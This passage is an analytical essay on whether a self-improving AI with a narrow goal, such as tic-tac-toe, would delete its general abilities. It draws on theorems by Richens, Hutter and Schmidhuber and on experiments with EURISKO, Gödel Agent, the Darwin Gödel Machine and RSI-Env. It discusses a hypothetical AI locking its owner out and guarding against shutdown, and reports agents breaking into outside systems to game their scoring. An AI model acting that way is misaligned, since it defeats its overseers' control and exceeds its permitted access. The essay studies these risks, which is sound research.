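The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. For example, an agent can toss a biased coin 100 times and choose between two buttons. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if at most k tosses are heads, and if it presses the right, it succeeds if more than k are. A competent agent presses the right button when k is small and the left when k is large. If it switches at about k = 30, the chance of heads must be about 30 per cent. Repeating this for every state and action yields a model of the whole environment.

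Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, and showed that a narrower range of goals is enough.

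Richens and colleagues show that the result is different for agents that must achieve every goal on the next step. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities, so it need not have learned them. These agents are more short-sighted than BoMAI, which uses a world model to plan across a whole episode that can contain many steps.

A tic-tac-toe table falls outside the theorem for another reason. A game takes several moves, but the table pursues only one goal. It can't follow a request to lose on purpose, or to lure its opponent into a corner square three games in a row. An agent that could carry out any request about the game would need to learn how its opponent tends to play. The table doesn't need to know this, because it never loses to any opponent.

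The table of replies is not a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because it contains no probabilities and cannot predict what an opponent will do next. One might object that it is still a model of the game, since an older result, the good regulator theorem, is often taken to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues reply that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller acts deterministically. Even a program that does the same thing in every state would meet that condition.

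The theorem therefore does not directly support the claim that a narrow goal requires general ability. It could support the claim indirectly if keeping the games going involved enough different subgoals, such as repairing a camera, buying electricity and calming a worried owner. However, the theorem assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, which rules out permanent loss of the computer. It also assumes that the transition probabilities never change. The case for staying general rests largely on permanent losses and unexpected changes.

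A 2024 theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt is closer to this case because it keeps the task the same and changes the environment. According to the theorem, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals in a familiar one. An AI that has to keep one tic-tac-toe board in use however its environment changes may therefore need to know more than an AI that can achieve any goal in an environment that stays the same.

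## Whether the AI becomes the specialist or builds one

An AI that needs to know a lot about its surroundings can still use a lookup table to play its game. It writes and checks the table, then looks up every move there while its general program monitors the camera and the power supply. To become a specialised program, the AI would also have to delete the general program. That would need a separate reason, because the table is built to make play faster, while the deletion would save only the memory and time that the general program uses.

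That saving depends on where the two programs run. If they share a computer, they compete for its resources. If the AI puts the table on a separate machine, the AI's size no longer slows play. It then has a reason to delete itself only if its goal penalises memory or computing time wherever they are used. The AI also has no reason to distrust the table, because the table cannot act against it.

### Hutter's general program

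A general program can, in theory, be almost as fast as the best specialised one. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described a program that achieves this for any problem with a formal definition. It starts from the definition, or from a known program p* that solves the problem, however slowly. For tic-tac-toe, p* might search every possible continuation of the game before each move. Hutter's program then runs three routines side by side, which he calls A, B and C:

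- **The prover (A)** gets 10 per cent of the computing time. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for proofs that some program p always gives the same answer as p* and never takes longer than a stated time limit.
- **The timer (B)** gets another 10 per cent. It works out the time limits of these programs for the present input and keeps track of the lowest.
- **The runner (C)** gets the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest limit so far for one step, then starts again and runs for two steps, then four, then eight. At each restart it switches to a faster program if the others have found one. When a run produces an answer, the runner prints it and stops all three routines.

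Each restart doubles the length of the run, so the steps wasted on all the earlier runs add up to fewer than the current run takes.

Let p be any program that has such a proof, and t(x) its time limit on input x. Hutter proved that his program needs at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The middle term often becomes negligible as inputs grow, because many time limits are quick to compute. Giving the runner a larger share of the time lowers the factor from 5 to just over 4, and Hutter wrote that he could not reduce it further. Schmidhuber gave a better figure when he described the method in his 2003 paper on Gödel machines. He put the factor below 1 + ε, where ε is any positive number, so that apart from the middle term the bound becomes

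(1 + ε) × t(x) + c

If ε is 0.01 and the input is large enough for c not to matter, the general program is at most about 1 per cent slower than the fastest program with a proof.

Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices (square grids of numbers). The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes a constant times n^2.81. Nobody knew whether some method needed only a constant times n² log n. If such a method and the required proof exist, Hutter's program already comes within a fixed factor of the method's speed on large matrices, even though nobody has discovered it. A specialised program that uses the n^2.81 method would never get faster.

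### The size of the constant

The constant c is large because the prover has to work through the shorter proofs before it reaches the one it needs. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of up to l bits, and the time to check each one grows roughly with l². Hutter's estimate is

c = 40 × 2^(l+1) × O(l²)

where l is the length of the proof about p, and O(l²) means at most some fixed multiple of l². A proof of 100 bits is only about as long as a dozen typed characters. Yet a computer that checked a billion proofs per second could need about 80 trillion years to get through all the candidates up to that length. Hutter called his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and accepted that they seemed to rule out using the program directly. He hoped that better theorem provers would lower them. More speculatively, he suggested that special forms of proof, which a computer can check exponentially faster,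 might reduce the constants to their logarithms.

An AI that plays many games incurs most of this overhead only once. The prover's work does not depend on the input, so the prover can save its progress and resume when the next input arrives. Once it has found a fast player for tic-tac-toe, the AI can use that player in every later game.

The program that Hutter's method finds need not be the smallest one, because it has to agree with p* on every input. Lomont's 96-entry table fails that requirement, since it has no answer for positions that its own moves rule out. Schmidhuber objected that Hutter's method wastes time looking for programs that work on all inputs when only the present one matters. A Gödel machine can use a program that doesn't work on all inputs, so it could adopt Lomont's table.

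### When the shortest program is a general one

For large problems, the minimal program may itself contain a general prover. Hutter showed this by using the shortest program that provably solves a problem as p*. His three routines add a fixed amount of code to that program. The combined program satisfies the same time bound as before, so for large inputs it is nearly as fast as the fastest. Hutter was writing about algorithms in general, not about AIs that rewrite themselves, but his result implies that an AI trying to become both short and fast could end up keeping its most general component.

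Tic-tac-toe is too small for this to apply, because the code for a prover would probably take up more space than the whole table. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a faster one. Hutter avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs that have no proof of correctness.

The table is also easier to verify than the program that finds it. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that no proof within the prover's own system can show that the general program is correct, because it would also show that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Hutter therefore had to argue for the program's correctness from outside the system.

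### Why a Gödel machine might not keep its searcher

Hutter's program keeps its prover because none of its routines can rewrite the others. A Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, so it keeps its proof searcher only as long as it cannot prove that it would do better without one. Schmidhuber suggests Hutter's methods as possible initial solvers for a Gödel machine. Such a machine would start with a general solver and a general proof searcher, and might later delete both.

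Hutter's result thus shows that an AI can remain general and still play nearly as fast as a specialised program. But it doesn't show that an AI would stay general if it could remove the remaining slowdown by specialising. That depends on how likely the AI is to need its general abilities again.

### What general ability is worth

These made-up numbers illustrate the trade-off. A generalist uses a table to choose its moves and gets 100 units of utility per period. The table alone gets 101, because it has no general program to run. Both have 10,000 periods left. In each period, the task has probability q of changing permanently. For example, the owner might replace the digital board with a camera pointed at a paper one. The table can't read photographs, so it gets nothing from then on, while the generalist learns to read them and still gets 100 per period.

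The generalist earns 1,000,000 units whatever happens. The specialist can expect

101 × [(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)^10,000]

| q | Chance that the task changes at some point | Specialist's expected total | Generalist's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,010,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1,005,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 in a million | 2% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 638,000 | 1,000,000 |
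| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | 101,000 | 1,000,000 |

The specialist and the generalist break even when q is about two in a million. The specialist gains 1 per cent in every period before the change, so it breaks even if it loses about 1 per cent of its periods on average. If a change happens, it comes on average about halfway through the run, so a 2 per cent chance of a change during the run means an average loss of about 1 per cent of the periods. When q is 0.001, the generalist wins by about ten to one.

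The break-even point rises if keeping general ability reduces earnings more or if that ability helps less. It would be about 160 in a million if the specialist earned 200 per period instead of 101, and about four in a million if the generalist could recover only half its earnings after a change. General ability also helps only if the AI can still achieve its goal after the change. If the owner loses interest in tic-tac-toe and wants to play chess, a generalist that cares only about tic-tac-toe gains nothing from being able to learn chess.

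So far the AI has had to choose at the start, but a generalist can also shrink later. With n periods left, shrinking now instead of one period later gains about 1 unit, while it adds a probability q of losing 100 units in each remaining period. Shrinking now is therefore better only if, roughly,

100 × q × n < 1

When q is 0.001, the AI should stay general until about ten periods before the end, and it then gains less than five units from the deletion. When q is two in a million, it should stay general for about half the run. A Gödel machine needs no special instruction to time the deletion this way, because it compares deleting now with later rewrites, which include the same deletion at a better time.

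### A dormant copy

An AI could also save most of the resources its general program uses without deleting it. It would store a copy, let the table play, and run a small monitor that restarts the copy when something changes. Laptops in sleep mode work similarly, with a low-power circuit that stays on to detect a key press.

Suppose running the monitor reduces the sleeping AI's earnings by 0.1 units per period, to 100.9, and the general program earns 100 per period after it wakes. How reliable the monitor has to be depends on q. If q is two in a million, the monitor has to catch only about one change in ten for the sleeping AI to earn more than a generalist that stays awake. If q is 0.001, the monitor has to catch all but about one change in 1,000, because the AI loses most of its earnings when a change is missed, while sleeping adds less than one unit per period.

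The monitor can easily catch a change that produces an input missing from the table, such as a photograph or a four-by-four board, because the look-up fails. If the owner switches to a version of the game in which three in a row loses, the change is harder to catch. Every position still has an entry, so the table keeps returning moves that suit the old rules. The monitor can catch this change by checking the results of games. A correct table never loses under the ordinary rules, so a single loss shows that the rules have changed or that the input or the table is wrong.

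That test fails if a faulty camera also reports the results. The monitor then needs a separate source of information, such as a second camera, and a way to compare the two. Even this would not help if the owner were planning to sell the computer, because every game would go well until someone switched off the machine, and the monitor could not start the copy after that. To detect the danger in time, the monitor would have to understand what the owner says and predict what he will do. This would require much of the general program's ability, so the monitor could no longer run on little computing power.

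The dormant copy is therefore a good compromise if most changes show up in the inputs or results and don't stop the machine. But it takes up storage, so an AI with a heavy enough penalty on memory use would still delete it.

### The general phase

An AI has to be capable before it can have good reason to shrink itself. A Gödel machine deletes its searcher only after the searcher has proved that the deletion is worthwhile. A seed AI that relies on estimates instead of proofs still has to compare the table with everything its general abilities might do for it later. Schmidhuber does not treat the general phase as a separate stage, but his design implies that it comes before the minimal program.

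The AI could easily have a perfect table on its first day and remain general for years. It can check the table quickly, but to justify deleting itself it has to show that it will probably not need its general abilities again, and this depends on the owner, the hardware and much else outside the game. In the illustration with q at 0.001, it would be general for all but the last ten or so of its 10,000 periods.

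Throughout the general phase, the AI has the same goal and abilities as one that will never shrink. A catastrophe of the standard kind Salib describes, in which an AI keeps improving itself, could therefore happen before the AI reduces itself to a harmless table, and shrinking afterwards would not undo it.

The prospect of shrinking gives the AI another reason to interfere with the world. A table cannot respond to new threats, so the AI has to guard against them before it deletes itself. It might install a backup power supply and store several copies of the table. It might also lock the owner out of the room so that he cannot change the board. Schmidhuber's example of a machine that spends ten years building faster hardware allows for long preparations, but Schmidhuber does not suggest that a machine would prepare this way before reducing itself.

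This further reason is weak in the illustration. Suppose the AI could lower q from 0.001 to one in a million before it shrank. The table would then earn about 5,000 units more than the generalist over the whole run, so the AI would give up at most about 50 periods of play to lower q. Threats that would stop the generalist too, such as being unplugged, are a much stronger reason for drastic measures, but they apply whether or not the AI intends to shrink.

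Designers who want the AI to shrink can try to shorten the general phase. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tests short programs that write proofs, so it can find a long, repetitive proof early, such as one that goes through the positions of tic-tac-toe one by one. His machine can also accept specially marked inputs from a teacher as theorems, without proving them. The designers could use such inputs to supply the table, along with a statement that the rules and the equipment will never change. Schmidhuber notes that such help can greatly speed up the search but may be dangerous. If the equipment did change, the machine might already have deleted the abilities it needed to cope.

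## What self-modifying programs have done

Unlike a Gödel machine, the self-modifying programs that people have built don't use proofs. Most try a change and measure the result, and some keep any change that leaves the program able to run. Their makers also had broader aims than playing tic-tac-toe, such as discovering mathematical concepts or repairing software. Even so, one of these programs replaced general reasoning with a small search program, and others got better in one area and worse elsewhere.

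### EURISKO

*EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that looked for new concepts in a field and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had earlier written AM, a program that found mathematical concepts by altering small pieces of code. AM eventually stalled because it could not find good heuristics for the new fields it reached. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could rewrite another.

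EURISKO had no single final goal. Each item in its memory had a score from 0 to 1,000, which reflected how compact the item was, how little computing time it had wasted and how often changes to it had been fruitful. The program therefore penalised its own parts for using time and memory, as premise 4 of the argument for shrinking requires. Its most general methods, such as generating candidates and testing each one, scored badly. They rarely produced anything useful, and Lenat found that writing a specific heuristic for a new situation was usually more efficient. But EURISKO kept them, and their low scores only made it less likely to choose them.

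EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction wargame in which players design fleets of warships under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts about the game by hand. EURISKO then simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules. Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge weapons. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won. EURISKO won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat weeded out bad heuristics about every 12 hours of running time, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

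The new rules are a real example of a task that changes. Many of EURISKO's specialised design rules became illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still held. One of these heuristics was to favour designs that were nearly extreme. EURISKO used it to design a ship with almost no defences, which filled a key role in the 1982 fleet. A program that had kept only its winning fleet from 1981 would have had to start again.

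Lenat also wanted EURISKO to rewrite the code that controlled the whole program, but he reported that this "always resulted in bugs". Its successful changes were to its concepts and heuristics. He later added tic-tac-toe and Go to check that its concepts about games were general. Tic-tac-toe was one topic among many, so mastering it was no reason to discard the rest.

According to an anecdote in print by 1984, EURISKO found that rules written by people tended to be better than its own, so it created a rule to delete every machine-made rule. The new rule deleted itself first. If it had lasted, it would have undone much of what the program had learned. EURISKO would have lost those rules because of a crude judgement about their quality, not because it had found that a smaller program could achieve its goal.

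### A search program for the Game of 24

Recent self-modifying programs rely on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write prose and code. An agent is a language model together with surrounding code that lets it run commands and act on the results. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, gave an agent access to all of its surrounding code. The code has a solver, which answers test questions, and an improver, which reads the whole program, measures the solver's score and decides what to change. The improver can also rewrite itself, so each round has the form

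(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

Here π is the solver, I is the improver, r is the solver's latest score and g is the goal. The improver used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers restricted the solver to the weaker GPT-3.5. On a test of mathematics in several languages, the rewritten solver scored 64.2 per cent, compared with 28.0 for the step-by-step prompting that the agent started from. When the researchers lifted the restriction, the score rose to 90.6 per cent, mainly because the agent began sending questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o. Although the agent's goal was to do well on a single test, using models with more general ability raised its score.

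The opposite happened in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, as in 8 × 3 × 1 × 1. The first solver got its answers from a language model. After failing six times to improve this solver, the agent replaced it with a search program of about 50 lines that did not use a language model.

The search program picks two of the numbers, combines them, puts the result back and repeats this until one number is left. There are 12 ways to pick an ordered pair from four numbers and four operations to try on each, so there are 48 possible first steps. The second and third steps have 24 and 8 possibilities, which makes

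48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216

sequences at most. A computer can try them all almost instantly, and the new solver scored 100 per cent. The text gives no score for the solver it replaced in that run.

This is the closest known parallel to the tic-tac-toe case among these systems, because a general agent found that a small fixed program was better at a narrow task. But the agent specialised only its solver. Its improver still used a language model, so the agent kept its means of further improvement. Its instructions had also strongly hinted at such a change, since they included exploring other methods if performance did not improve. In several other runs, the agent kept the language model in its solver and improved the solver by adding code to check the answers.

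Gödel Agent was free to remove its improver. In 4 of 100 trials on the mathematics test, the program ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had mistakenly changed its improver in a way that made further changes impossible. These changes were programming errors, whereas a Gödel machine would delete its searcher to gain more reward.

Yin and colleagues also started the agent with better methods for the Game of 24. The agent then reached its limit sooner and did not improve the part of itself that makes improvements. This fits the view that an agent improves its general abilities only when doing so helps with its task, although the language model's limited ability could also explain the result.

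### Agents that must stay able to edit code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does not allow an agent to lose the ability to modify itself. The system started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studied records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The copy joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Weak copies could join too, because a later improvement might build on one of them.

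The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gained better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and procedures for reviewing their own work. The language models stayed the same. Versions of the system without self-improvement or without the archive did worse.

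Zhang and colleagues chose coding because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, and they assumed that an agent with a higher score would also be better at improving itself. This makes sense for building better coding agents, but it doesn't address goals such as playing tic-tac-toe, where the programming skill needed for self-improvement is no help. If the system had evolved tic-tac-toe players instead, a lookup table could have earned a perfect score, but the system would have discarded it because it couldn't edit code. The designers' rule that agents must be able to edit code therefore preserves their ability to modify themselves, whatever the goal.

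Other systems have changed their own method of improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to keep its archive of agents and pick from it. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines a task agent and an agent that makes modifications in one program that can rewrite both. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents and Gödel Agent with gains in more than one domain.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another variation called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which decides which agents to develop by estimating how productive each agent's whole line of descendants will be. This is closer to Schmidhuber's design, in which the value of waiting includes the rewrites that the searcher could still find. By this measure, a lookup table would have little value as an ancestor even if it played well.

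### Gains that do not carry over

When a system selects agents by their score on one test, the surrounding code can become specialised for that test. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) compared the Darwin and Huxley versions with their own system, ELITE. The first two chose which agents to develop by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems. ELITE wrote several changes separately, inspected the code, combined the changes that seemed compatible and checked that the result still ran, without using any test results.

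These are the average scores from three runs of each system with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in per cent:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The two systems that selected agents by their Pro scores gained more than 26 points on Pro and almost nothing on the other two tests, while ELITE gained on all three. The two systems' final Pro scores come from the same 60 tasks used to select their agents, so part of their gain may apply only to those tasks.

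This is a mild form of specialisation, because the other abilities barely declined, though they did not improve. The effect was weaker in a single run with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 16.7 points on Pro and 6.0 on Verified, and its Polyglot score did not change.

### Broad and narrow goals in RSI-Env

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared broad and narrow goals more directly. Unlike the previous systems, its agent could also retrain its own language model. The agent started with the model Qwen3.8-27B and a very simple surrounding program that let it run commands and summarise its own history.

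Each run had ten rounds of up to three hours. In a round, the agent could rewrite the surrounding code, train the model on examples it had made, or both. The new version took over in the next round if it loaded and ran, whether or not it was better. A separate controller, which the agent could not modify, provided the training service, stored the versions and held the final tests.

The researchers set seven tasks with three kinds of goal. One task was open-ended, with the goal of improving in any direction. Three were capability-directed, each naming a broad area, either reasoning, knowledge or tool use. The other three were benchmark-guided, each naming a particular test, and the agent could request its scores on that test during the run. For every task, the researchers compared the agent's attempt to improve itself with attempts by two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra,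 to improve the same agent. They report one run for each combination, 21 in all.

The table shows the scores, in per cent, of the agent that improved itself under the first two kinds of goal. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, AIME 2026 tests competition mathematics, Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests practical work on a computer, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. The average is the unweighted mean of the four scores.

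| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA | Average | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 | 53.2 | – |
| Open-ended | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 | 54.0 | No |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 | 52.3 | Yes |
| Tool use | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 | 58.7 | No |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 53.3 | Yes |

The knowledge run looks most like an AI narrowing itself. The agent first rewrote the surrounding code, raising its SimpleQA score from 82.0 to 85.0 per cent. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model, raising the score to 88.0. Meanwhile, its GPQA Diamond score fell by 12.2 points and its Terminal-Bench score more than halved.

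But the agent had no reason to give up science for factual knowledge. As in every other run, it was told to preserve its other abilities, and it had no access to the final tests that would have shown the loss. The fall was therefore probably an accident, whereas the argument for shrinking is about an AI that removes abilities it has no use for. The agent also gained 13.4 points in competition mathematics, which nobody had asked for, and its average over the four tests hardly changed. Qu and colleagues give only final scores for the other tests, so it is unclear whether the new code or the retraining caused the fall in science.

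A broad goal did not prevent such losses. The open-ended run gained 8.0 points on GPQA Diamond but lost 4.8 on SimpleQA. The tool-use run had a narrower goal, but it had the best average and lost points on only one test. There was only one run for each goal, so much of this could be chance. For instance, the tool-use run's gain on Terminal-Bench was from 11 of 89 tasks to 13.

Making a specific test the agent's goal helped in two cases out of three. The agent scored 18.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 60.0 on AIME, higher than with the corresponding broader goals. On SimpleQA, however, its score fell to 65.6 per cent, even though that test was its goal and it could ask for its score. A narrow goal therefore does not ensure that an agent finds changes that help achieve it.

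In the open-ended task, GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger improver, rewrote the surrounding code ten times in a little over an hour, and the agent's AIME score dropped from 53.3 to 36.7 per cent. Only two of the 12 runs with open-ended or capability-directed goals changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both were the agent's own runs, on reasoning and knowledge.

### Generality before self-modification

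Most of these systems get their general ability from a trained model that the agent does not rewrite, so they can stay general even when the code around the model becomes specialised. The Darwin Gödel Machine can fill its code with tools for editing Python files, but its model can still translate a letter or explain a chess opening. Connecting the same model to a different program would make those abilities usable again.

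In current agents, training supplies nearly all of the general ability before the agent changes any of its own code. Self-modification then adds tools and procedures that make better use of that ability. A seed AI, by contrast, was supposed to gain most of its intelligence by rewriting itself.

A seed AI that replaced itself with a table would destroy the result of its own earlier improvements. By contrast, an agent that stops using a language model, as Gödel Agent's solver did, usually destroys nothing, because the model runs on someone else's computers and remains available. The agent saves the time and cost of calling the model but still has access to general ability, much like an AI that keeps a dormant copy of itself.

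*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), by Schaul of Google DeepMind, contrasts programs that start with broad competence, such as language models, with those that learn a skill from scratch. AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself, is his example of the second kind. Such a program can be superhuman at its task without ever having had general abilities to lose.

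Schaul also gives a reason why self-training could make a general system narrower. An agent that produces its own training data may drift or lose abilities unless the data stays varied in every area that matters to the people judging the agent. The knowledge run in RSI-Env fits this warning, since the agent trained on a few dozen examples it had written for one purpose, but that may not be why its science score fell.

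His own example of self-improvement has a narrow aim, but the system does not shrink to a specialised program. He imagines a system whose observer only wants a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Inside the system, an agent earns a point for every new proof that a checking program accepts. It builds up smaller results and becomes a better mathematician until it proves the hypothesis. Its abilities grow because the designers reward intermediate results, so it does not have to work out for itself that general ability would help.

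### What a narrow task leaves open

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents given a bounded evaluation task had broken into outside systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. A narrow task therefore does not always limit a general system to the methods its designers expected. The agents' knowledge of computers and networks was useful for learning about the score, even where the task itself did not require it.

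EURISKO had found loopholes too. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. These designs were legal in the tournament, whereas the agents in METR's report broke into systems that were not part of their task.

This supports the view that general ability can help with a narrow goal, though not in the way it helps Omohundro's chess robot. The robot gathers resources to win more games, whereas an agent that wants a high score may use its abilities to affect the scoring. A program with the goal of playing perfect tic-tac-toe would gain nothing from affecting the scoring. An agent that had learned to maximise its tic-tac-toe score might keep its general abilities long after it had a perfect table, in case they could raise the score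 in some other way. METR's finding concerns one incident, and the agents' reason for acting is inferred from their behaviour.

### The premises these results bear on

The first premise of the argument for shrinking is that the AI accepts the rewrites that best serve its goal. Real systems do this only roughly. In the 100 trials of Gödel Agent on the mathematics test, performance dropped at some point in 92 trials, and 14 finished below the starting score. When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's checks that each new version still worked, its average score over the three tests fell from 62.7 per cent at the start to 52.0 per cent. A seed AI that relied on trial and error could delete an ability it still needed, or keep one it would never use again.

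Premises 2 and 3 require a trivial goal that a small fixed program fully achieves. The Game of 24 comes close to meeting both, and Gödel Agent found such a program without being told what to write. The programming tests do not meet them, because no agent solved every task and a general model therefore always had more to do.

Premise 4, that spare abilities use up time or memory, is true of all these systems, but this use rarely counts against the agent. A full run of 30 rewrites by Gödel Agent cost about 15 dollars, mostly because its record of earlier attempts kept growing. The researchers paid this, and it did not affect the agent's score. EURISKO did count resource use against its parts, but it had no trivial goal that would have made most of them useless.

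The last step, in which the AI removes its own generality, has not been tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any agent that takes this step. In RSI-Env, every change to the surrounding code must preserve the connection to the model. Gödel Agent could have deleted its improver after solving the Game of 24, but its instructions were to keep improving, and it gained nothing by stopping.

None of these experiments combined the conditions needed for a proper test. Such a test would give an agent a goal it can finish, penalise it for storage and for every call to its model, and allow it to remove both the model and the improver. It would also vary the chance that the task changes later, because the case for staying general depends on that chance.

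## What follows for Friendliness in the design of a seed AI

Without such a test, a designer who expects a seed AI to shrink can rely only on the arguments. If an AI with a narrow goal reliably turned into a lookup table, its designer could leave Friendliness out. If it stayed general, the designer would need to know whether Friendliness could survive the AI's rewrites of itself, and whether keeping the AI narrow by other means could replace Friendliness.

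### Leaving Friendliness out

A tic-tac-toe table needs no goals that benefit people, because it can't do anything to them. The case for building a narrow seed AI without Friendliness is therefore strong if all of these conditions hold:

- A small program fully achieves the goal.
- The rules and the equipment will not change in a way that the program can't handle, and the AI has good evidence of this.
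- The goal penalises the AI for the time and memory that its general abilities use.
- The penalty also covers work that the AI hands over to other programs or to people.
- The AI does nothing harmful before it shrinks.

A designer who is 95 per cent sure of each of the five conditions should be about 77 per cent sure (0.95⁵) that all five hold, assuming the possible mistakes are independent.

The third condition is easy to overlook, but an AI with nothing left to do would not necessarily fade away. In 2001, Yudkowsky considered what a general AI would do after achieving a goal that no later event could undo. Every action would then have the same value, zero, so the AI would have no basis for choosing between them. He thought there were three likely outcomes. The AI might do nothing, lock on to an old instrumental goal that it had failed to cancel, or act at random. In a seed AI, random actions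 would include changes to its own code, which would soon destroy it unless it was good at repairing itself. None of these outcomes is an orderly reduction to a small program. If the leftover instrumental goal was to acquire computers, for example, the AI would keep acquiring them after achieving the goal they were meant to serve.

The owner saves effort by leaving out Friendliness but does not bear all the risk. If the AI shrinks too far, the owner is left with a lookup table that fails when the rules change. If the goal turns out to be less narrow than it looked, the AI stays general and gives no weight to anyone's welfare, which endangers everyone. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI would have reason to convert the solar system into computing machinery, even though it might gain extremely little, if its goal took no account of what was there before.

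The saving would also be worthwhile for only a few projects. People can write the program themselves if they already know a small one that achieves the goal, as they do for tic-tac-toe. If nobody knows whether such a program exists, they can't count on the AI to become one. The Game of 24 is in between. Any competent programmer could tell that a short search would solve it, but Gödel Agent still saved someone from having to write the search. A designer could run an AI on such a task and keep only the program it produced.

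### Friendliness as a reason to become general

Yudkowsky's 2001 design has Friendliness as its only final goal. Everything else the AI wants, including self-improvement, gets its value from Friendliness in this way:

1. Self-improvement will probably lead to a more effective future AI.
2. If the future AI is Friendly, being more effective will let it do more for people.
3. So a Friendly AI has a reason to improve itself.

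In this design, the AI wants something only if it expects that thing to serve Friendliness, so Friendliness does not have to overrule other goals. In the cleanest version, the AI has only final goals, decisions and beliefs, and an instrumental goal is just a belief that one event will lead to another.

Even when a subgoal is valuable, an action that achieves it may not be. Yudkowsky considers a case where C usually leads to B and B usually leads to A, but C never leads to A. An AI that wants A should then usually want B, but not when B results from C. For example, suppose practice usually makes an AI more capable, and a more capable AI usually does more for people. Practising a game that nobody plays may make the AI more capable in a way that helps no one, so a Friendly AI would have no reason to practise it. Even a Friendly AI therefore has a reason to gain only the abilities it expects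 to be useful.

The programmers may foresee later consequences that a young AI cannot. Suppose they want it to spend most of its time improving itself rather than helping the few people within reach. Yudkowsky called it an incorrect "hack" to make self-improvement a second final goal with a higher value than Friendliness. The programmers want the AI to improve because a more powerful Friendly AI would benefit humanity later, so they should give it this reason. Most of the value in its goal system then comes from the good it expects to do in future, so it spends most of its effort on self-improvement. If it is a commercial product, it may spend that effort on tasks for its users instead. It still does some good in the present, partly to learn from experience what Friendliness involves.

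This explains well why a Friendly AI would become general. People's needs are varied and change unpredictably, so a fixed program can't meet them all. But other goals also have these features. An AI whose goal is to play as many games of tic-tac-toe as possible could reason in the same three steps, with "more games" in place of "more for people". Yudkowsky in effect accepted this when he listed self-enhancement and curiosity among the convergent instrumental goals. He thought this was convenient for designers, because a Friendly AI would acquire such useful behaviour without any change to its specification.

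So Friendliness isn't needed to make an AI improve itself. It determines what the AI uses its abilities for, and it also affects which improvements are worth the risk. Take a Friendly AI whose work is worth 100 units to people. A rewrite would raise this to 150 if the AI stayed Friendly, but would cost people 1,000 units if it did not. If p is the chance that it stays Friendly, the rewrite is worth making only if

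150p − 1,000(1 − p) > 100

which requires p to be above about 95.7 per cent. Compare an AI that makes 100 paperclips, and would make 150 after a similar rewrite, or none if the rewrite changed its goal. It should go ahead if

150p > 100

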